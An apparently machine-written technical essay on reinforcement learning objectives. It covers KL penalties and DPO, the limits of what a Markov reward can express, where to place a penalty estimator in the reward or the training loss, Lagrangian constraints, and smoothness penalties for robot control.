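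$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2|x)}\right)$$

The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt x and would be very hard to compute, because it sums over all possible answers. It cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Training then adjusts the language model so that the predicted probabilities of preferring each answer match people's choices as closely as possible.

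Treating the robot's two routes as answers shows what the method converges to. If people's choices follow the rewards 1.0 and 0.8, they prefer the short route in σ(0.2), or about 55%, of comparisons. At β = 0.5, the formula gives 55% when the robot takes the short route 27% of the time, the same share as with the KL penalty. The share stays well below 55% because the reference took the short route only 20% of the time, and people's slight preference for it is weak evidence for taking it more often.

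The equivalence holds only if the choices follow the logistic model. If everyone in the data prefers the short route, no finite difference in reward fits perfectly, and the fit keeps improving as the quiet route's probability approaches zero. This happens at any penalty weight β, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves. Unanimous data are common when there are few comparisons per prompt, and the designer then depends on stopping training early or on the model generalising from other prompts.

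*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well such a policy generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward. The identity doesn't resolve this question because it describes only the optimum, and two training methods with the same optimum can behave differently where data are sparse.

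### Where the equivalence ends

Doubling every reward doesn't change an ordinary learner's best policy, but when there is a penalty, it has the same effect on that policy as halving β. For example, doubling the robot's rewards to 2.0 and 1.6 while keeping β at 0.5 reduces the quiet route's share from 73% to 64%.

Skalse and colleagues identify exactly which changes to a reward leave various results the same, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The table applies their theorems to four common changes. "Same" means that the change leaves the result unaltered in every such task. The last column covers preferences between gambles, such as the choice between a certain mediocre episode and an even chance of a good or a bad one.

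| Change to the reward | Optimal policies without a penalty | Optimal policy with an entropy bonus | Q-values | Preferences between gambles over whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a potential-based bonus | Same | Same | Can change | Same if all starting states have equal potential |
| Multiplying every reward by a positive number | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Moving reward between possible next states without changing the average | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
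| Lowering the reward of an action that is already worse than the best | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The entropy bonus column also holds for a KL penalty towards any fixed reference policy that gives every action a positive probability. Such a penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward term that is the same before and after the change.

When a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward belongs in the first row, because it equals a bonus from the constant potential −c/(1 − γ).

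The table also shows how much an observer can learn about a reward from behaviour. An ordinary optimal policy reveals very little, since a robot that always takes the short route would do so whether that route was better by 0.2 or by 20. If the robot also has an entropy bonus of known weight, its choices reveal the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues find that noise is similarly informative in human comparisons. People who always choose the better option reveal only the order of the options, but if they make more mistakes when two options are close, as the logistic model assumes, the frequency of mistakes reveals how close the options are. This inference depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form and on seeing each comparison many times.

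### Goals that no reward can express

Some goals have no equivalent Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. Suppose a designer can say which policies are acceptable and wants a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward does this.

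Their smallest example has two states with two actions in each, and it is easy to adapt to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot can take North Street or South Street to a customer, and either street back. The designer wants it to return by the other street, so that neither street gets the noise twice. The states are "at the depot" and "at the customer's", and the acceptable policies are "out by North, back by South" and "out by South, back by North".

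Let x_N and x_S be the rewards for going out by each street, and y_N and y_S the discounted rewards for coming back. Then

$$(x_N+y_S)+(x_S+y_N)=(x_N+y_N)+(x_S+y_S)$$

The left-hand side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right-hand side adds the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand side would be larger, which is impossible. A reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the other two optimal as well. Abel and colleagues report that this example fails for any discount factor and any way the actions move between the two states.

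Part of their proof of a different theorem implies that a reward can rank all acceptable policies above all others only if any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. This is because a learner can reach an optimal policy from any starting policy through improvements that each change the action in just one state, and under such a reward no improvement can lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one. The robot's two acceptable policies fail this condition because they differ in both states, and changing the action in either state alone gives an unacceptable policy. The same problem arises if a designer wants a robot on a grid to move in the same direction everywhere, whichever direction it picks.

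Meeting this condition may not be enough if the designer also requires the acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose the designer objects only to using South Street both ways. The other three policies are connected, and a reward of 1 for each trip along North Street ranks all three above the fourth. But by the same equation as before, no reward makes all three equally good and the fourth worse.

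In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state that the learner never reaches. They have the same return, so no reward can rank one above the other. This example is less troubling because a designer rarely has reason to care about the difference, unless the robot might later start somewhere else. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) also discusses this case.

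To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Real goals aren't random sets, so these figures don't show how often designers run into the problem. A designer with a small model of the environment can check for it using an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and solves a set of linear inequalities for the rewards.

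Whether a reward can express a goal can depend on where the learner will operate. Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward that expresses the same goal, even though no single reward expresses it in both.

### What a penalty on the policy adds

No reward alone can make "73% quiet" the only optimal policy, because the expected return is linear in the policy's probabilities. Adding a KL penalty makes this possible. It follows from Cao and colleagues' formula that, for any policy with positive probabilities, some reward makes that policy the optimum under the penalty.

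Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. One of them is regularised reinforcement learning, which they define as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r_t-\alpha F[\pi(s_t)]\right)\right]$$

F can be any function of the action probabilities in the current state, and α is its weight. With α = 0 the objective is ordinary reward maximisation, so regularised objectives can express everything a Markov reward can. Subramani and colleagues compare them with several other extensions, including rewards with a memory and rules in formal logic, and prove that in each comparison both sides can produce rankings the other can't. A KL penalty fits the definition even when its reference policy varies between states,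 because the part that depends on the reference policy can go into the reward, leaving only an entropy bonus.

Whether anyone should want a mixture for its own sake is a separate question. According to classical expected utility theory, a person with consistent preferences never ranks a gamble between two outcomes above both of them. Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that break such rules are reasonable. For the delivery robot, one can defend the mixture as a precaution against errors in the reward, within the limits of the guarantee above, or as a way to keep the robot's movements unpredictable. If neither reason applies, the designer may have chosen the penalty to help training and got the mixture as a side effect.

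A penalty of this kind doesn't help with the two streets. It is calculated separately for each state, and if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, the penalty for that action is a fixed amount. The penalty then works like a reward, so the equation that ruled out every reward also rules it out. With a strong entropy bonus, the robot would choose a street at random on each trip and return by the street it had taken out about half the time.

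The designer has to express the connection between the two trips another way. One option is to use several rewards, set a minimum return for each, and accept only policies that reach every minimum. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that this method can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the robot, one reward could count trips along North Street and another could count trips along South Street, each with a minimum of one trip per delivery (ignoring discounting).

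A simpler solution is to include the street the robot took on the way out in its state. Whether it comes back by the other street then depends only on the current state and action, so an ordinary reward of 1 for doing so is enough.

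## Placing a penalty in the reward or in the training loss

A designer who has chosen a KL penalty must also decide where to put it in the training code. The objective is the total reward minus β times the total divergence from the reference policy. The designer can subtract each step's penalty from that step's reward, and the learning algorithm then treats it like any other reward. Or the designer can leave the rewards unchanged and add the penalty to the loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the policy's parameters.

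Putting a penalty in the reward and putting it in the training loss give different algorithms. A reward counts towards the value of every earlier action that led to it, so a learner with the penalty in its reward avoids states where it will incur the penalty. A penalty added to the loss separately for each state changes only the action probabilities in that state.

### Paying later for an earlier choice

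Suppose a learner chooses between two actions, X and Y. Y gives a reward of 0.8 and ends the episode. X leads to a state where the learner can get a reward of 1.0, but only through an action that the reference policy takes 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always taking that action is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3.

With the penalty in the reward, X is worth 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the learner picks Y. With the penalty in the loss, X is worth the full 1.0, so the learner picks X. It then incurs the penalty anyway and scores 0.7 on the written objective, although Y would have scored 0.8. (This ignores any penalty on the choice between X and Y. If that choice has a KL penalty towards an even split, the learner picks X 27% of the time with the penalties in the reward and 88% with them in the loss.)

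Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe the same difference for policy-gradient methods. Many of these methods update the policy after each action using

$$\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}\;-\;\beta\,\nabla D_{KL}(s_t)$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and D_KL(s) is the divergence in state s. To follow the written objective, the update must also subtract later penalties from the return:

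$$\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}-\beta\sum_{t'>t}D_{KL}(s_{t'})\Big]-\beta\,\nabla D_{KL}(s_t)$$

Schulman and colleagues suggest thinking of the divergence as a penalty for "mental effort". The shorter formula counts the effort of the current choice but not the effort it will require later. If the reference policy is uniform, the shorter formula gives the usual per-state entropy bonus, while the longer one gives true maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the learner also seeks out states where it can act randomly and still do well.

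They compared the two formulas on Atari games, with three runs per game. They had tuned the settings for the shorter formula, but the longer one performed as well or possibly better. This is weak evidence for either placement.

### An entropy bonus that keeps an episode going

The effect on later states can also be harmful. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studies soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for robot control that puts an entropy bonus in both the reward and the training loss. In the paper's simplest test, the learner walks along a chain of five positions. Each step brings a reward of −0.05 until the learner reaches the last position, where the episode ends. A learner that acts at random has an entropy of about 0.7, so with a weight of 0.2 it receives a bonus of 0.14 per step. Each step before the end is then worth about +0.09, so the learner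 does best by never finishing.

Soft actor-critic with this fixed weight hardly ever reached the end. The learner succeeded when Yu and colleagues removed the bonus from the reward but kept it in the policy update, and also when they kept it in the reward but subtracted its running average. The learner also solved the task with the algorithm's usual procedure, which lowers the weight during training, but took longer.

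A simulated two-legged robot also collected more entropy bonuses by prolonging an episode. It could earn 300 for walking to a distant point and lost 100 if it fell, but at one stage of training it did the splits on the ground and stayed there. The bonuses had become very small by 2 million steps, but the robot had still not recovered. Across a range of control tasks, removing the bonus from the reward gave similar or better results.

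An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy differ by a constant. This constant has no effect in the training loss because its gradient is zero, but adding a positive constant to the reward favours longer episodes. Schulman and colleagues found that the constant made a big difference when they trained agents with Q-learning on Atari games.

The better placement therefore depends on why the designer wants the randomness. Putting the penalty in the loss is better if the randomness is only meant to make the learner explore, because the penalty doesn't distort which states the learner seeks. But it optimises the wrong objective if the designer wants low total divergence for its own sake.

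### The two parts of the gradient

With language models, a further problem arises because programmers can't compute the divergence over all possible answers. They estimate it from answers that the model writes. Let k(y) be an estimate from one answer y, chosen so that its average over the model's own answers equals the KL divergence. The parameters affect this average in two ways, by changing the value of k(y) for a given answer and by changing how often the model writes that answer. The product rule gives

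$$\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)k(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla k(y)+\sum_y k(y)\nabla\pi(y)$$

Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), this equals

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla k(y)]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}$$

Training software that differentiates the loss treats the sampled answer as fixed, so it computes only the first part. A policy-gradient method treats the reward as a fixed number and multiplies it by ∇log π(y), so it computes only the second part. In general, the correct gradient is the sum of the two.

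Two estimators are common. Writing π and π_ref for the probabilities of the sampled answer, they are

$$K1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{ref}},\qquad K3=\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi}-1+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{ref}}$$

K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average, because the extra terms in K3 average to zero. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single answer, and it usually varies less. That makes it a better estimate of the divergence, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that it doesn't make K3 a better loss.

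For K1 in the loss, the reference policy drops out of the gradient, leaving ∇log π. Its average is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

K1 in the loss therefore has no effect on average, whatever the penalty weight, but it adds noise to each update. Because the first part of the gradient is zero, the second part is the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is correct.

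For K3 in the loss, only the term π_ref/π contributes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla K3]=-\sum_y\pi_{ref}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, although K3 measures the reverse one. Tang and Munos, who use the opposite names for the two divergences, call the resulting regularisation incidental. Multiplying the extra terms of K3 by any number λ leaves K3's average unchanged but multiplies its average gradient in the loss by λ. Two programmers could therefore report the same divergence and the same β even if one applied twice the penalty.

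### Which way each placement pushes

The delivery robot example illustrates all four combinations. The reference policy takes the short route 20% of the time. Suppose the robot currently takes each route half the time, and training adjusts the log-odds of the short route. The table gives the gradient of the penalty after one delivery by each route. A positive value means that the update makes the short route less likely, moving the robot's policy towards the reference. The correct average is 0.347.

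| Estimator and placement | After the short route | After the quiet route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.458 | 0.235 | 0.347 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.158 | −0.065 | 0.047 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Using K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction with little noise. When a task reward is added, however, it leads to the forward KL optimum, which differs from the intended optimum mainly when the penalty weight is low.

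K3 in the reward is far more dangerous than it looks in the table. Suppose the robot now takes the short route only 2% of the time. K3 is then 6.7 for the short route and 0.02 for the quiet one, because K3 is large whenever the two policies disagree about an action, in either direction. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore discourages the robot from returning to the short route, although the reference takes it far more often. K1 would be −2.3 for the short route, so subtracting it would increase the reward for returning to that route. In this example, K3 in the reward drives the robot further from the reference whenever the robot takes the short route less than 20% or more than about 66% of the time.

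### Answers made of many tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, so the problem of X and Y returns. An early token may cost little itself but lead to text that the reference would rarely write. Tang and Munos show that the correct gradient weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s|y_{<s})}{\pi_{ref}(y_s|y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|y_{<t})$$

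Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t. Earlier log-ratios drop out because a token can't affect what came before it. A loss that penalises each token separately omits the terms for later tokens (s > t), even if its gradient for the current token is correct.

To measure the effect, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, once with K3 in the loss and once with a correct gradient for each token. Both runs reached about the same reward at any given distance from the reference model. They suggest this happened because the policies stayed so close to the reference that the forward and reverse divergences were nearly equal.

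They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using only the penalty. The models started far apart, and putting K3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse divergence. The per-token gradient reduced it, and estimates that included later tokens reduced it faster. The choice of estimator may therefore matter little when training is short and strongly penalised, but much more when the learner moves far from its reference.

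### The 2025 placement experiments

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model wrote five answers to each problem, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of the other four.

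In these runs, the model learned from answers written by its current version. Large training runs are often asynchronous, which means an older version of the model generates answers while updates continue. Shah and colleagues tested this setup with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and with β = 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10.

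| Estimator and placement | Current answers | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable at several weights | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every weight | Unstable |
| K3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss should have matched training without a penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Llama became unstable at three of the four penalty weights, while Qwen was more robust. Shah and colleagues suspect that the noise this term adds caused the instability. They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to the large error and variance in its gradient. A more specific possible cause of that collapse is the push away from the reference shown in the robot example.

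For the two stable placements, they compared the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging 32 answers per question over three training seeds. K1 in the reward did better on every task. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. A relative gain of 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. The results support putting K1 in the reward, but they don't establish that its main benefit lies outside the training domain.

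Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct average gradient, just as its two rows in the robot's table add up to 0.347. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This setup outperformed K3 in the loss alone and did best of all on the science questions, while K1 in the reward did best in mathematics. This suggests that K3 does worse in the loss alone because part of the gradient is missing, not because of K3 itself.

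The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell as β rose with both stable placements, and when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, it did best without a penalty. A placement that in effect penalises less would therefore look better at the same β. Comparing models at equal distances from the reference, as Tang and Munos did, would help to rule out this explanation. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL divergence and found it lower with K3 in the loss, as one would expect from K3's gradient, but they say this doesn't directly explain the difference in accuracy.

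In the asynchronous runs, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient for whole answers, because the model that writes the answers is not the same as the one being trained. The two stable combinations still prevented the instability that appeared without a penalty. On MATH, K1 in the reward again gave better final results than K3 in the loss on every evaluation task. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that regularly replacing the reference with a recent version of the model can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

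### When normalisation makes the reward placement fail

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues agree that a per-token loss omits the later terms, but they reach a different conclusion about putting the penalty in the reward. When they did this and trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, all three runs collapsed.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so the strength of a penalty inside the reward varies between questions. If the model solves a question with probability p and rewards are 1 or 0, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it means that GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. A small penalty with weight β then has an effective weight of about 2β for a question that the model solves half the time and 10β for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts.

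Putting the penalty in the reward also causes a problem when every answer in a group is correct. The rewards would otherwise be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group, but normalisation turns even a tiny difference in divergence into a full-strength update, as it does with tiny differences in length.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because they did not divide by the standard deviation in their runs on current answers. Dr. GRPO, the variant they used for asynchronous training, does not divide by it either. The two studies are therefore compatible, and a designer needs to know how the algorithm normalises rewards before choosing where to put the penalty.

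Yao and colleagues propose normalising the task reward alone and then subtracting the penalty for the current and later tokens:

$$\hat A_t=\frac{r-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}-\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_s|y_{<s})}{\pi_{ref}(y_s|y_{<s})}$$

The weight β then has the same meaning for every question, and an early token is still penalised for the departures that follow it. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

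| Model and test | No penalty | K3 in the loss | Penalty after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 27.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 34.2% | 50.9% | 42.2% |
| 30 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 53.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
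| 30 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 45.2% |

The new method was much better for the largest model, but K3 in the loss beat it for the middle one, so a correct gradient evidently doesn't guarantee a better model. The standard deviations, mostly 2 to 5 points, come from resampling the answers and so don't measure variation between training runs.

### Correcting the penalty inside the loss

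A programmer can also correct the gradient without moving the penalty. Tang and Munos point to a third estimator, K2, defined as half the square of K1. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is K1 × ∇log π, which for a single decision is the same gradient that K1 contributes when it is in the reward. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that implementations may rely on principles for measuring a divergence when the term actually serves to guide optimisation.

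K3 also contains the ratio of the reference's probability to the learner's, which can become very large. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the learner gives it 0.1%, K3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by 1 − 100 = −99, while K2 multiplies it by only log(0.01) ≈ −4.6. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the penalty to whole answers, where such ratios are especially unstable. It compares K1, K2 and K3 on Sudoku puzzles, reports that the choice was crucial for stable learning, and uses K2 in its method.

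*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes another correction, which multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the older policy that wrote the answer. Because this ratio also depends on the parameters, differentiating it restores the missing part of the gradient. The terms with π_ref/π then cancel, leaving the ratio times K1 × ∇log π. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive the weighting that different forms of the penalty need when an older policy has written the answers. Correcting each token's gradient still doesn't make an early token's gradient include the penalties on later tokens.

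Practice varies. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training library open-instruct applies a fixed penalty in the loss, while many recipes for reasoning models use no KL penalty. *What Broke & Why*, a guide from November 2026, advises putting K1 in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected form of K3. For GRPO with its usual normalisation, the collapses that Yao and colleagues observed are a strong reason to follow this advice only if the penalty is also moved outside the normalisation. The guide also recommends recording the estimator and its placement with every training run, since β alone doesn't specify what penalty the learner received.

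## Penalty weights, hard limits and smooth robot motion

A designer may know which behaviour is acceptable but not which penalty weight would produce it. A city might require the delivery robot to take the quiet route for at least 80% of its deliveries, or an engineer might know that a joint must not turn faster than 10 radians per second. The designer can state such limits as constraints and let the training algorithm find the weight.

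### How a multiplier finds the weight

In a constrained problem, the learner maximises its expected return J(π) while keeping one or more expected costs within limits:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le d_i$$

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) defines each cost in the usual way, as a discounted total over the episode. For the delivery robot, the cost is the share of deliveries made by the short route, and the limit is 0.2.

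A common way to solve the problem is to give each limit a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. With one limit, the algorithm improves the policy on J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) and then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the cost is weighted more heavily. When the policy is below the limit, λ falls, and it reaches zero if the policy would stay within the limit without the penalty.

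If the robot takes the quiet route with probability p, its objective is 1 − 0.2p + λ(p − 0.8), so λ works as a bonus for quiet deliveries. At λ = 0.2, the bonus offsets the reward the robot loses by taking the quiet route. This value is also the rate at which average reward falls as the required share of quiet deliveries rises, so raising that share from 80% to 81% would lower the reward by 0.002 per delivery.

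### A mixture that no fixed reward can single out

The best policy within the limit takes the short route 20% of the time and the quiet route 80%, and earns 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. No fixed reward for the two routes can make this mixture the only optimal policy, because expected return is linear in p. A bonus of exactly 0.2 for the quiet route makes every mixture optimal, including many that break the limit. With any other bonus, the optimal policy always takes the same route.

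The same difficulty arises when the multiplier is adjusted during training. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.01, and the robot fully adopts the best policy for the current λ in every round. At first it always takes the short route, and λ rises by 0.008 per round. Once λ passes 0.2, the robot switches to the quiet route, and λ falls by 0.002 per round until the robot switches back. In the long run it spends four rounds on the quiet route for each round on the short one. The average over rounds meets the limit, but each round's policy uses only one route. If the designer keeps only the last policy, the robot either breaks the limit or earns 0.8 instead of 0.84. Keeping several policies and drawing one at random for each delivery would recover the mixture.

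An entropy bonus makes the mixture stable. With an entropy weight of 0.1, a fixed bonus of 0.339 for the quiet route gives it a share of 80%. But the fixed bonus needed depends on the rewards. If the short route's reward rose to 1.1, the quiet route's share would fall to 60%, whereas a multiplier would rise until the share returned to 80%.

A single reward can therefore fail to replace a limit on an average, even when the designer knows the correct multiplier. A limit on every delivery is easier to express as a reward. If the robot must never take the short route, any bonus above 0.2 is enough. The designer can also turn the average into a rule for each delivery by adding a counter to the robot's state and giving a bonus above 0.2 on four of every five deliveries. The best policy then follows a fixed schedule, which an ordinary reward can specify.

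The two kinds of limit also protect people differently. A robot that randomly takes the quiet route with 80% probability meets the city's requirement on average, but it has a 32% chance of taking the short route at least three times in any ten deliveries. Residents who care about the noise in each week need a limit that applies to every week.

### Charging for abrupt commands

Engineers have tried to express a preference for smooth motion in nearly all of these ways. Many walking robots run a policy that chooses a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second, and a simple controller turns the gap between target and actual angle into torque. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that simulations often assume motors that respond instantly and have no torque limits. A policy trained in such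 a simulation can come to depend on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't produce.

The most direct remedy is a charge in the reward for changes in the action a:

$$r_t=r_t^{task}-w_1\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|-w_2\|a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}\|$$

If the actions are target angles and there are 50 steps per second, a change of 0.1 radians per step is a commanded speed of 5 radians per second. The w₁ term penalises this speed even when the motion is steady, while the w₂ term penalises only changes in speed, which correspond to commanded acceleration. Neither term measures how the joint actually moves, and the designer can't work out w₁ or w₂ from a motor's specifications. Since the penalties are part of the reward, the learner also accounts for the jerky corrections that an action will require later.

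### Penalising the policy's sensitivity

A policy can also produce jerky motion because it reacts too strongly to small changes in its input, such as sensor noise. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a loss penalty for this, called CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness):

$$L_{CAPS}=\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|+\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\tilde s_t)\|$$

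Here π(s) is the policy's action without exploration noise, and s̃ is a randomly disturbed copy of the state. The λ_T term compares actions at successive steps, so when the actions are target angles, it also penalises commanded speed. The λ_S term compares actions in similar states and doesn't correspond to a particular physical quantity. CAPS doesn't directly affect the learned values, so the learner isn't rewarded for reaching states where smooth control is easier.

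Penalising every change has a cost when the task needs quick movement. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise changes of direction and speed instead. If an action rises by 3 and then by 2, CAPS gives it the same penalty as one that rises by 3 and falls by 2. Their method, Grad-CAPS, compares the successive changes Δa_t = a_t − a_{t−1}:

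$$L=\|\Delta a_{t+1}-\Delta a_t\|\;\tanh\!\left(\left\|\frac{1}{a_{t+1}-a_{t-1}+\epsilon}\right\|\right)$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The difference is 5 for the zigzag and 1 for the steady rise. The same expression appears in the w₂ term of the reward penalty, so both methods control the same commanded acceleration, but in different parts of the training code.

The tanh factor is meant to make the penalty independent of the scale of the actions by roughly dividing it by the total displacement. This works for large displacements. But when displacements are well below 1, as is common when actions range from −1 to 1, the factor is close to 1 and barely changes the penalty.

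The table gives results for two simulated bodies trained with soft actor-critic. Action change is the average size of the change in action from one step to the next, in hundredths.

| Penalty | Half-Cheetah reward | Half-Cheetah action change | Humanoid reward | Humanoid action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,060 | 6.76 | 7,530 | 1.13 |
| CAPS | 10,126 | 4.11 | 7,076 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAPS | 13,092 | 6.08 | 8,014 | 0.75 |

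On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, CAPS made the actions much smoother but reduced the reward by more than a fifth. Grad-CAPS kept the reward but reduced the average change in action by only 10%. On the humanoid, Grad-CAPS came close to CAPS in smoothness without the loss of reward. The measure favours CAPS, which penalises exactly this quantity. Even so, when Lee and colleagues combined CAPS with another algorithm on a pole-balancing task, the average change became six times larger, so a smoothness penalty doesn't guarantee smoother actions.

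### Lipschitz bounds

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input:

$$\|\pi(s_1)-\pi(s_2)\|\le K\,\|s_1-s_2\|$$

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, applied this idea to walking robots. Despite the name, a Lipschitz-constrained policy (LCP) is trained with a penalty in the loss:

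$$L_{LCP}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|^2\right]$$

The designer chooses the weight λ but does not set K. The penalty is an average over the states the robot visits, so the policy can be very sensitive in a few of them if the reward is high enough.

The penalty also depends on how random the policy is. For a single Gaussian action with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ that is the same in every state, it equals λμ′(s)²/σ². If the mean changes by 2 per unit of input, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 16 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1. The learner can therefore reduce its penalty by acting more randomly without making the mean any smoother, which doesn't smooth the motion of a robot that later runs on the mean alone.

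Spectral normalisation instead builds the bound into the network. It divides each layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma_{max}(W)}$$

If the functions between the layers don't stretch their inputs either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by K raises the bound to K. This bound holds for every input, including states that never came up in training. The bound can be much stricter than necessary, because one layer may stretch a direction that the next layer discards. Shin and colleagues applied this method to humanoid walking.

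K has no clear physical meaning, because the input mixes angles, speeds and commands. It also doesn't limit acceleration. If a foot striking the ground changes a measured joint speed by 10 radians per second within one time step, a policy with K = 0.1 may still move a target angle by 1 radian.

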